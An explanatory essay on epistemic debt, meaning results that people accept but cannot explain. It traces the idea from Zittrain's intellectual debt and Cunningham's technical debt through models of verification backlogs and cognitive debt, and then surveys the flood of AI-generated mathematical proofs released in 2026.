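# Epistemic debt: results that are established but that people no longer understand

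## What epistemic debt is

Epistemic debt is the set of results that people accept and use but nobody can explain, together with the problems this lack of understanding later causes. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Examples include a drug that works for reasons no pharmacologist knows, and a theorem whose proof a computer has checked but no mathematician has followed. The problem is much older than AI, but it has become pressing because AI systems now produce proofs, code and findings faster than people can study them.

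*Intellectual Debt* (2019), an essay by the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, is the best-known description of the problem. The 2022 book chapter that grew out of it begins with two drugs. One is modafinil, which doctors prescribe as Provigil for narcolepsy and other sleep disorders. More than 3,500 patients took it in safety evaluations, yet the section on how it works in its label on file with the FDA, the US drug regulator, begins, "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." The section then lists findings that researchers have not been able to combine into a full explanation. Modafinil attaches to the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical dopamine away from nerve cells, and it does not wake mice that lack this protein. But haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, cancels the waking effect of amphetamine in rats without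 affecting that of modafinil.

The other drug is aspirin, which was explained earlier than Zittrain says. Zittrain dates its discovery to 1897 and its explanation to 1995. But according to the Nobel Foundation's *John R. Vane*, Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin works by stopping the body from forming prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that take part in inflammation, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1982 for discoveries about them. By 1975 biochemists had also identified the enzyme that aspirin inhibits, according to Proteopedia's *Aspirin effects on COX aka PGHS*. Zittrain's date comes from *How aspirin works* (1995), a report in the University of Chicago's newspaper, the Chronicle, on the university's own researchers. Michael Garavito's team had found in more detail how aspirin acts on the enzyme. Aspirin splits in two, and one part stays permanently inside a tunnel in the enzyme, where it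 blocks the raw material for prostaglandins.

So the first real explanation took 74 years, and the finer one 98. The correction matters beyond historical accuracy, because whether a result counts as explained depends on what people want to do with it, and each explanation let them do something new. Vane's result connected the drug to a process in the body. Garavito's suggested why aspirin completely disables the form of the enzyme that the stomach relies on but only partly blocks the form involved in inflammation, which gave drug designers a difference to exploit.

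### True, checked and understood

A result can be true and checked but still not understood, as a simple piece of arithmetic shows. Adding the odd numbers in order gives square numbers: 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. For someone who has only tried cases, the claim that this pattern always continues is a conjecture, a statement that people think is true but have not proved. A proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by the rules of logic, that settles every case. The key step here is one line of algebra. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², which is the next square. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. It will accept this proof at once, and it will also accept a correct proof that is many thousands of lines long.

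The claim was true before anyone tried it. A person or a program that has gone through the algebra has checked it. But a reader can confirm that line of symbols and still have no idea why squares, of all things, should turn up. The reason is visible in a picture: take a square of dots, *n* by *n*, and lay an L-shaped border of new dots along two of its sides. The border needs *n* + *n* + 1 dots, and that is the next odd number. Someone who has seen this can do four things that the mere checker may not be able to do:

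- Say why the result holds: each odd number is exactly the border that turns one square into the next.
- Say when it would fail: start at 3 instead of 1 and the corner dot is missing, so every total falls one short of a square (3, 8, 15).
- Use the idea on a new case: layers around a cube of dots need 1, 7 and 19 dots, and the totals are the cubes 1, 8 and 27.
- Repair it when it breaks: if the sum has to start at 3, add 1 at the end.

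Programmers have arrived at much the same tests. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued four decades ago that the essential part of a program is a "theory" in its programmers' heads. Ginac (2026) summarizes this theory in *Epistemological Debt* as the knowledge that lets them explain what the program does, modify it and diagnose it when it fails. In teaching, *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) uses the ability to explain, test, modify and justify a piece of work as the criterion. Ginac also controls for inattention by telling people who fail such a test to look again. If they then get it right, they had the understanding but were not using it.

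The main advantage of these tests is that they all concern what a person can do in front of others. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) argues that defenders of understanding lose the debate once they let opponents treat understanding as a private mental state, which looks optional next to a cure or a proof.

Mathematics separates checking from understanding more cleanly than any other field. Angjelin Hila (2026), in *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem*, calls AI proofs certified by Lean the sharpest case of reliably true knowledge that people no longer need to understand to use. The check is weaker in medicine. A trial shows that a drug worked in the patients who took it, but concluding that it will work in other patients relies partly on knowing how it works. In both fields, we can still reasonably call a result established if the evidence or proof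 is good enough for people to accept it as true. Understanding can also come first, since mathematicians often have a good idea why a conjecture should be true long before anyone proves it.

### From technical debt to intellectual debt

The comparison with debt comes from software. Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992) describes a program for managers of short-term securities, which his team released early and whose mature parts they then rewrote many times. Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development, provided that a rewrite soon pays it back. Until then, every minute programmers spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill. Programmers now use the term "technical debt" for the future work a team creates by choosing a quick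 solution.

In the 2009 video *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham explains that what a team owes is understanding. Programmers learn how to think about a problem by building and using a first version, and they repay the debt by reworking the code until it looks as if they had known all along. If they only add features, the program eventually contains no understanding of the problem, and the interest on the debt stops all progress. Many programmers take the metaphor to mean sloppy code that somebody promises to tidy later, but Cunningham rejects that reading and says he was never in favour of writing code poorly.

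Zittrain applied the comparison outside software. In the chapter's short description, intellectual debt is what accrues when discovery runs "answers first, explanations later". Industrial drug discovery has long worked this way, by trying substances on mice and keeping what helps. Zittrain argued that machine learning brings the same pattern to almost any subject, because a trained system can predict well without offering a theory of why its predictions hold. People incur the debt when they accept such answers without looking for the theory. Intellectual debt in this sense is the same thing as epistemic debt.

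Both cases are called debt, but Cunningham's programmers could fix theirs by rewriting the code to match what they had learned. Modafinil is a finished product that is not fully understood, so somebody has to find out how it works. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown, but he sees three dangers in leaving such results unexplained: failures nobody can predict, systems that use one another's output, and a drift of research away from basic science.

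### How far the comparison with a loan holds

The principal is whatever nobody can explain. Ginac, writing about software, defines it as the share of a system's behaviour that no maintainer currently has a theory of. Interest is the extra work people do because the explanation is missing, such as testing drugs for interactions. Pharmacologists who know how two drugs act can predict some of their interactions. Otherwise they have to test the combination, and ten drugs make 45 pairs while a hundred make 4,950. Zittrain notes that the number of tests grows exponentially once combinations of three or more drugs are included. Nobody runs them all, and many interactions are discovered when patients fall ill. Repayment means finding the explanation, as Vane did.

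Unlike financial debt, epistemic debt has no lender to send a bill or refuse further credit. The closest equivalent to a lender's power, in Zittrain's account, is the control that shifts from a system's users to its designers when people rely on unexplained answers. Nobody keeps accounts of the debt either, so a society can accumulate it without noticing. As a remedy, Zittrain proposes a collective "balance sheet" of where people have used answers without a theory.

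Epistemic debt also has no fixed due date, which makes it look more like an uninsured risk than a loan. Ginac expects the debt in a software system to come due when something fails and nobody available can work out why. The predicted sign is that engineers notice faults as quickly as before but take longer to diagnose them, though no study has yet tested this. So a result that never fails, and that nobody builds on, may cause no problems.

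The work needed to clear an epistemic debt can also grow or shrink. Ginac argues that in software it grows with time and staff turnover, but for aspirin it shrank. Garavito's team relied on X-ray images of enzyme crystals, and on a way of growing those crystals that took six years to develop. No chemist in 1897 could have produced that explanation, so waiting was sensible for that part of the debt.

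The people who take on epistemic debt are often not the ones who bear its consequences. *AI Debt*, an article about AI output that people pass on without enough checking, defines the debt as having a debtor and, frequently, a different "burden bearer", such as a judge, teacher or colleague who has to correct the work. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the same transfer in research, where checks that authors skip fall to reviewers who cannot reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis. Aspirin is a milder case, because the arthritis patients who took huge daily doses got pain relief as well as stomach trouble that a better-understood drug might have spared them.

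### Whose understanding is missing

Most people who take aspirin cannot say how it works, but this is harmless because a biochemist can. Nobody can say how modafinil works, and only this kind of gap is epistemic debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for software teams, arguing that a gap in one developer's knowledge need not matter while a colleague can fill it, but becomes a problem when no colleague can. Margaret-Anne Storey, a software researcher quoted by Willison (2026), coached a student team that blamed messy code for its difficulties until it emerged that no member could explain the design.

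Some cases fall in between. A single expert may hold the explanation and then retire, or the explanation may go out of date, which happens to programs but not to theorems. Ginac imagines an engineer who designed a payment service's safeguard against charging customers twice. She later reviews and approves AI-written changes to the code around it. When duplicate charges appear, she checks her safeguard first and finds it working, because the fault is in one of those changes, which she never worked through herself. The example illustrates how a system can fall into epistemic debt while the person who understands it best still maintains it.

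Writers have coined several other "debts" for neighbouring problems. They are easier to tell apart by what is missing, and in whom.

| Term | What is missing | In whom or where |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt (Cunningham) | Rework that a quick solution put off | The code |
| Intellectual debt (Zittrain) | The theory behind an answer that works | Society as a whole |
| Epistemological debt (Ginac) | A current theory of what the software does | Everyone who maintains it |
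| Cognitive debt (Tavantzis and colleagues) | The understanding that the work requires | A person or a team |
| Comprehension debt (*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*) | The ability to explain, test, modify and justify AI-assisted work | A learner or a team |
| Verification debt (*Managing Verification Debt*) | A check | The output, and then whoever receives it |

Usage has not settled. Tavantzis and colleagues report that recent work uses "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for groups. But *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* takes "comprehension debt" from a study that applied it to student teams. And James O'Sullivan (2026) recounts in *Intellectual Debt After Generative AI* that the MIT Media Lab researchers who wrote of "cognitive debt" in June 2025 were studying individuals writing essays. The split between person and group is therefore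 a poor guide. "Cognitive debt" works best as the name for the part of the gap that is in people, when a person or team has produced work with AI that they could not explain or redo unaided.

Verification debt differs from the other debts because it concerns checking. A proof that Lean has accepted but nobody has followed adds to epistemic debt and leaves little verification debt. A scientist who can explain every line of an unchecked analysis has verification debt but little epistemic debt. *Managing Verification Debt* points out that repeated agreement among AI models is not independent evidence, so asking several of them whether they agree is not enough to verify a result.

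Some authors use "epistemic debt" more narrowly. Ionescu, Schlund and Schmidbauer (2020), in *Epistemic Debt*, applied it to technical ignorance in manufacturing. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) measures it in beginners, as a score for what they produce with AI minus a score for what they can repair alone. Novices with unrestricted access to AI scored 92.4% on the first and 23.1% on the second, a debt of 69.3 points. This is cognitive debt in the terms defined above, because the students could not repair their programs but an experienced programmer probably could. A whole class can have high debt scores without producing any result that nobody understands.

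## How results come to outrun understanding

Epistemic debt grows when a field accepts results faster than its members can work out why the results are true. Terence Tao's essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how this happens in mathematics by following a result from its first proof to the textbooks.

### From proof to textbook

Tao starts with a naive goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and adds a condition whenever people could meet the goal with something nobody wants. A count of solutions would include wrong ones, so somebody has to verify each solution. A verified proof may be one that nobody can follow, so somebody has to explain it. Even a clear proof adds little to the field until other mathematicians accept it and use its ideas, and editors and referees organise much of that work. The most important results also have to enter the textbooks. This gives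 five stages: generation, verification, exposition, publication and what Tao calls canonicalization, in which mathematicians find the most natural version of a result, improve on its first proof and teach it to students. The last three stages make up digestion, the work of turning an established result into something a community understands.

Generating proofs is now cheap. Tao cites the First Proof project, which tests AI on research problems whose solutions the contributors know but have never posted online. Experts graded answers to ten such problems from four AI systems, which used models publicly available in late May 2026. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a flawless or nearly flawless solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao's essay still asked readers only to suppose that AI would become reasonably good at research mathematics. By December,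 the Princeton professor Mark Braverman (2026) could mention AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in passing in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

Verification also takes much less effort than it used to when AI can translate the argument into the language of a proof assistant, a process called autoformalization. Nobody then has to trust the author's care or reputation. Without autoformalization, a person still has to read the proof. Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising AI argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically himself. Such readers are scarce. Tao reports that sites such as the Erdős problems database, a collection of open questions, already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the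 proof, and some of the people who submitted one say they are not qualified to.

AI saves less time on exposition than its fluent writing suggests. Tao finds that it often spends pages on trivial steps, hurries past the new idea and fails to connect the result to earlier work. He expects this to improve, but he also worries about proofs that read too smoothly. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, from which readers can tell that they should slow down. If AI removes these traces, readers lose one way of learning a field's unwritten knowledge. Tao learned this from reading Jean Bourgain's papers when he was young. They frustrated him, but he learned a great deal because he had to work hard to understand them. Tao is an exceptional reader, and other people may learn more from a smoother text.

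Publication and canonicalization still depend on human time. Referees are volunteers who get little credit. Tao thinks AI could screen out papers that are poorly checked or lack attribution, but cannot replace a community's acceptance. Canonicalization is the slowest stage because it needs broad agreement, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Many applications have to wait for it, and AI systems learned mathematics from theories that earlier generations had organized.

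Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, objects that all five stages begin only once somebody has a claim to prove. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation went through every stage, but the decisive step came earlier, when Turing saw that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be studied mathematically. The objection is a fair criticism of the list as a description of mathematical research, but it matters less for epistemic debt, which concerns results that already exist. If AI also becomes good at finding new questions, people will have even more results to digest.

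Speeding up an early stage of mathematical work moves the backlog to a later one. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, and papers faster than referees can read them. He also expects more published proofs than mathematicians can work into textbooks. He describes this as a move from an era of proof scarcity to one of proof abundance.

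Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce and a proof was a reasonable sign of other progress. A mathematician who solved a hard problem usually developed a new technique along the way, which students then learned. Tao fears that AI will separate solving problems from developing and teaching new techniques, because companies have a financial incentive to maximise the number of famous problems solved. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Tao accepts that refereeing was under strain before modern AI, but in October 2026, introducing his talk *Math 2.0*, he blamed the current state of mathematics on "excessive emphasis" on solving open problems automatically.

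### How fast the backlog grows

One line of arithmetic describes the queue:

Backlog next year = backlog now + new results − results digested

Suppose that 372 results arrive at once, about as many as in OpenAI's October 2026 release, and that 40 expert teams are free to study them. If each team needs six months per result, the teams can study 80 results a year and finish the batch in about 4.7 years. If a batch this size came every quarter, 1,488 results would arrive each year and the backlog would grow by 1,408 a year. After the first year, a new result at the end of the queue would wait more than 17 years.

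The number of teams and the six months are illustrative. Braverman puts the US academic research community in mathematics at roughly 8,000 people. If each team has three members, 40 teams would occupy 120 people, or 1.5% of that community. Keeping up with quarterly batches would take 744 teams, or 2,232 people. More than a quarter of American research mathematicians would have to spend all their time explaining results that AI had produced.

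If AI tools cut each team's time per result from six months to one, the 40 teams would digest 480 results a year, but the backlog would still grow by 1,008 a year. Choosing which results to study makes a larger difference. If only one result in twenty is worth a team's time, about 74 a year need attention, and the 40 teams can keep up without new tools.

Mathematicians can ignore most results, which is the main reason to doubt that an abundance of them must lead to a crisis. One good explanation may cover dozens of proofs that use the same method, and a result that nobody uses adds nothing to epistemic debt. But somebody has to pick out the few results worth understanding, which is hard to do without reading a good part of the rest. An ignored result can also become important years later, when another proof turns out to depend on it.

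### How fast a researcher can go

A similar calculation applies to one person. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which the researcher spends 50 understanding the mathematics and 50 on everything else, such as calculating, coding and writing. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project takes 55 days. If everything else takes no time, the project still takes 50 days. A researcher who insists on understanding can therefore work at most twice as fast, however good AI becomes at the other tasks.

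If understanding takes a share *u* of the work and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*s*) times as fast. As *s* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*u*. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up.

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) reports an overall productivity gain of only around 50%, which is within this limit, even though AI often does in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours. The post compares this to a trip from London to Rome, where a plane ten times as fast would not shorten the door-to-door journey by much. The formula gives a 50% gain if understanding takes up half the working time and AI makes everything else three times as fast.

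Dynomight nevertheless believes that mathematics could go a lot faster with humans still involved. That is possible if people change how they work, or if AI also helps them to understand. Making understanding 25% faster would raise the limit in the example from 2 to 2.5. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) thinks that 2026 was the year when some uses of language models began to improve his understanding of mathematics on balance, but says that the effect is still relatively small. Both writers are reporting personal experience, and neither measured the effect.

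The limit applies only to researchers who insist on understanding their results. Researchers who don't can publish much faster, which puts pressure on everyone else to do the same wherever hiring and funding depend on output.

### An economic model of cognitive debt

Shuchen Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents an economic model of this pressure. Each person in the model has cognitive capital, which is the ability to reason and check without AI, and cognitive debt, which grows as they use AI to produce work they could not reproduce, verify or correct alone.

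In every period people make two choices. One is AI substitution, *a*, the share of demanding mental steps that they hand to AI, from 0 to 1. The other is deliberate practice, *x*, such as working through a derivation by hand. Using AI purely as a tutor or checker, in a way that still makes the person reason, counts as *a* = 0. Four equations then describe what happens:

- Output in normal times: *k* · *G*(*a*, *q*)
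- Output when AI fails: *k* · *G*(*a*, reduced *q*) − *κzb*
- Capital next period: (1 − *δ*)*k* + *ℓ*(1 − *a*) + *νx*
- Debt next period: (1 + *r*)*b* + *d*(*a*) − *ρx*

Here *q* is the quality of the AI, and *G* is the factor by which it multiplies a person's output. The factor is 1 without AI and rises with use, but by less and less. In normal times debt has no effect on output, so nobody notices it. When AI fails, or a task is beyond its abilities, output falls because the AI helps less and because of a penalty that depends on the person's debt, the severity of the failure (*z*) and a constant (*κ*).

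People lose a fraction *δ* of their capital each period and rebuild it by doing steps themselves (the *ℓ* term) or by practising. Debt grows by *d*(*a*) when they hand over steps, and the last steps handed over add the most because they involve the hardest reasoning. Debt also compounds at rate *r*, since a gap in the basics makes it harder to learn later material and spot errors. Only practice reduces the debt. Meng sets *r* at 0.10 and *δ* at 0.04 in the simulations. At that value of *r*, the existing debt of somebody who stopped using AI but never practised would double in a little over seven periods.

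In the model, people lower their estimate of the chance of an AI failure after every period without one, and then hand over more of their thinking. The true risk rises with the ratio of debt to capital across the whole economy, so it grows while perceived risk falls. Meng calls this a cognitive "Minsky moment", after the economist Hyman Minsky, whose theory of financial fragility the model borrows.

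In Meng's model, rational people take on some debt because the gains come at once, while the harm comes later and falls partly on others. Near a threshold, expected losses from a crisis rise faster and faster as the debt ratio grows. After a failure, people under strong pressure to maintain their output may use more AI instead of rebuilding their skills. People also use more AI than is best for society, so Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with the debt ratio. The most skilled people in the model gain most from AI, use it most, lose skill fastest and can end up less able than people who started behind them.

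These results depend on Meng's assumptions. Meng assumes that debt compounds faster than capital decays, which does much to make the debt ratio rise. The ratio's steady rise in calm periods also depends on dropping the practice terms from both equations, as Meng's proof does, although elsewhere in the model people choose to practise. Perceived risk falls because people in the model judge it by past failures alone, and Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole system would not necessarily relax. Reliance on AI would also stop rising if the AI's quality, which in the model gets worse as people depend on it, fell fast enough to put them off.

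The reversal between skilled and unskilled people occurs only if we also assume that AI helps skilled people most. Meng points out that if it helps less skilled people more, they lose skill faster. The equations and simulations are not fitted to data, so they show that a spiral of growing reliance is possible, but not that one is happening.

The model does point to a weakness in the backlog calculation, which held the number of expert teams fixed. Those teams are made up of people with cognitive capital, and Meng treats society's ability to catch AI errors as a public good that depends on everyone's capital together, so individuals have too little reason to maintain their own. If experts lose the habit of working proofs out, they will digest fewer results each year while the number of new results rises.

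### Evidence from publication records

Even before language models existed, scientists had trouble absorbing the research their fields produced. Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied what happened as ten large fields grew between 1960 and 2014, using about 90.6 million papers and over 1.8 billion citations. For each field and year, they measured how unequally citations were distributed among papers, how little the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed by the next year, and how many papers ever reached the most-cited 0.1%.

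Citations are spread extremely unevenly across papers. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* reports that in large fields, new papers rarely gain attention gradually and are unlikely to disrupt existing work. According to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), the researchers think this happens because overloaded scientists judge a new paper by how it relates to research they already know. New ideas that arrive too quickly also compete for attention and keep one another from being noticed.

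That is close to Tao's worry about proofs, but the evidence has a gap. Fields grow as they age, and an older field may settle on a set of classic works for good reasons. Chu and Evans admit in their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule out the passage of time as the cause of both trends. Citations also measure attention rather than understanding, which is harder to count.

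Hao, Xu, Evans and colleagues (2024) later studied AI's effect on these patterns in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which Nature has since accepted. They analysed 41.3 million natural science papers from several eras of AI. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Yet science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics, because AI-assisted work moved towards areas with plenty of data. AI-assisted work also prompted less follow-on engagement. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may take up AI first, which could explain part of the gap between users and non-users.

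*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports more positive results. It associates AI adoption with more novel papers and more short- and long-term citations, though the size of the benefit depends on how researchers use AI. Both findings can be true, since each paper may combine ideas in a new way while researchers as a group concentrate on the same few areas.

Language models then made writing easier. Liang et al. (2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that, by September 2024, models had altered up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers. Mathematicians were relatively slow to adopt language models, which now produce many of their proofs.

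Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how researchers' output changed after they began using these models. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, dated January 2018 to June 2024. They trained a detector on human-written abstracts and rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract it flagged. They then compared each adopter's submission rate before and after that point with that of similar non-adopters. They excluded core AI research because its rapid growth would have distorted the comparison.

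Adopting a language model was associated with a 36.2% increase in papers on arXiv, which covers mathematics, physics and computer science. The increase was 52.9% on bioRxiv, for biology, and 59.8% on SSRN, for social science and law. The largest increases, up to 89.3%, were among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which fits the idea that the models mainly saved people the work of writing in a second language. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the models caused the increase. Authors may start using a model just when they have more papers to write, and the detector misses anyone who heavily edits the model's output.

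Adopters also cited a wider range of work. They were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the papers they cited were more recent and slightly less well known. This counts against the simple claim that AI narrows science. But Hao and colleagues looked at the topics scientists study, and a scientist can read more widely while working on the same crowded topic as everyone else.

More worryingly, good writing no longer helps people choose which results deserve attention. Among papers written without a language model, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with one, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published. Expert review scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference showed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on an author's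 reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the researchers the models had helped.

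## The mathematical results of 2026

The first famous proof by an OpenAI model came in May 2026, and experts were able to read it and improve on it within weeks. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human has read. AI systems settled many other well-known problems in between. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 claimed solved in 2026, all with AI. One of the 13 is a candidate theory in physics rather than a theorem.

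### From May to September

In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, among *n* points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n*. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found a counterexample to the conjecture. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* called the method "clever" and "elegant". According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. By August they had also used it in other problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five follow-up papers, one of which disproves a conjecture that any finite set of real numbers produces either a great many different sums or a great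 many different products.

That August announcement presented ten results by an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. One result concerns groups, which are systems of reversible operations such as the rotations of a cube. It shows that some groups cannot be approximated by shuffles of finitely many objects. Another gives the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only whole-number grid point inside it. OpenAI's staff wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated every argument into Lean.

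At least one of the ten results was easy for specialists to grasp. Only a day later, Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, called the new group simple and easy to describe. Another of the ten shows how quickly two players' chance of success falls when they have to win many copies of a quantum game at once. Yuen had mixed feelings because he had spent a couple of years in graduate school working in that area.

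Reports differ on what the August results cost. OpenAI said the "total number of tokens" (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) behind the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, took this to mean up to $2,000 per problem. OpenAI's wording fits a total better, which would make the average about $200 per problem, in line with the costs in the First Proof tests. Neither figure includes failed attempts. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, said the company had tried other major problems without success.

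In September, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can ever break down, with speeds that become infinite. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and it published the whole argument in Lean. Human specialists were already close. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that Tristan Buckmaster had described his progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, hours before OpenAI's announcement. Their work built on a research program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any outside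 force.

### The October release

OpenAI's 21 September notice, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a model in training since 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result.

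*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days later. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solutions of special cases for another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of them.

It is less clear how many of the results were machine-checked. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a critique of the release, report that 162 papers were verified in Lean, but that figure probably counts problems, not papers. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems (156 of 372), and OpenAI was still adding more. If 162 is the number of problems, 210 had no machine-checked proof. The repository included a warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

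By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The withdrawn papers were in algebraic geometry and failed because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes at Princeton, found several papers in his field too vague to count as proofs, so he could not point to a specific flaw in them. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile that fills space without ever repeating, but he thought the paper was needlessly hard to read and probably typical. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as raw data for now.

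Alex Kontorovich, chair of the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said one proof would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

One of the most important results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A formula called the zeta function equals zero at certain points inside a vertical strip, and the hypothesis states that all these points lie on the strip's centre line. The closer they are to that line, the more evenly the primes are spread. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge of the strip. OpenAI's 199-page proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. The standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is therefore wrong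 by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For the approximately 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, this bound allows an error of about 10²¹, or some 5%. The full hypothesis would reduce the possible error to around 10¹².

Experts could assess this proof quickly. The statement in its Lean version is only nine lines long, and its main step, according to the paper, is to combine two existing methods of comparison. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Other papers are harder to assess because they depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other results from the same release, which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed.

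### The Unique Games proof

Suppose every town on a map needs one of *k* colours, and every road has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for each colour at the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one town, following the rules along the roads, and starting again with another colour if they lead to a contradiction. But if even the best colouring breaks a few rules, this method fails, because following one of those rules can give the wrong colour to every town beyond that road.

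The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell maps that have a colouring obeying 99% of the rules from maps on which no colouring obeys more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If the conjecture is true and, as is usually assumed, those problems have no fast solution, then no efficient method can tell the two kinds of map apart.

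The conjecture is important because it would show that many known methods are the best possible. For example, the Max Cut problem is to divide a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A known method always achieves at least about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture has similar consequences for a range of optimization problems.

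Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, heard a rumour of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, when a friend texted to ask whether he was close to a solution. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. OpenAI released its proof on 6 October with a Lean certificate, a file that anyone can use to recheck the proof by computer.

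Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for as long as Aaronson, her husband, had known her. She read the paper that night, and Aaronson published some of her texts to him. She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. Many citations were irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining how it avoided results that seem to make such an approach impossible.

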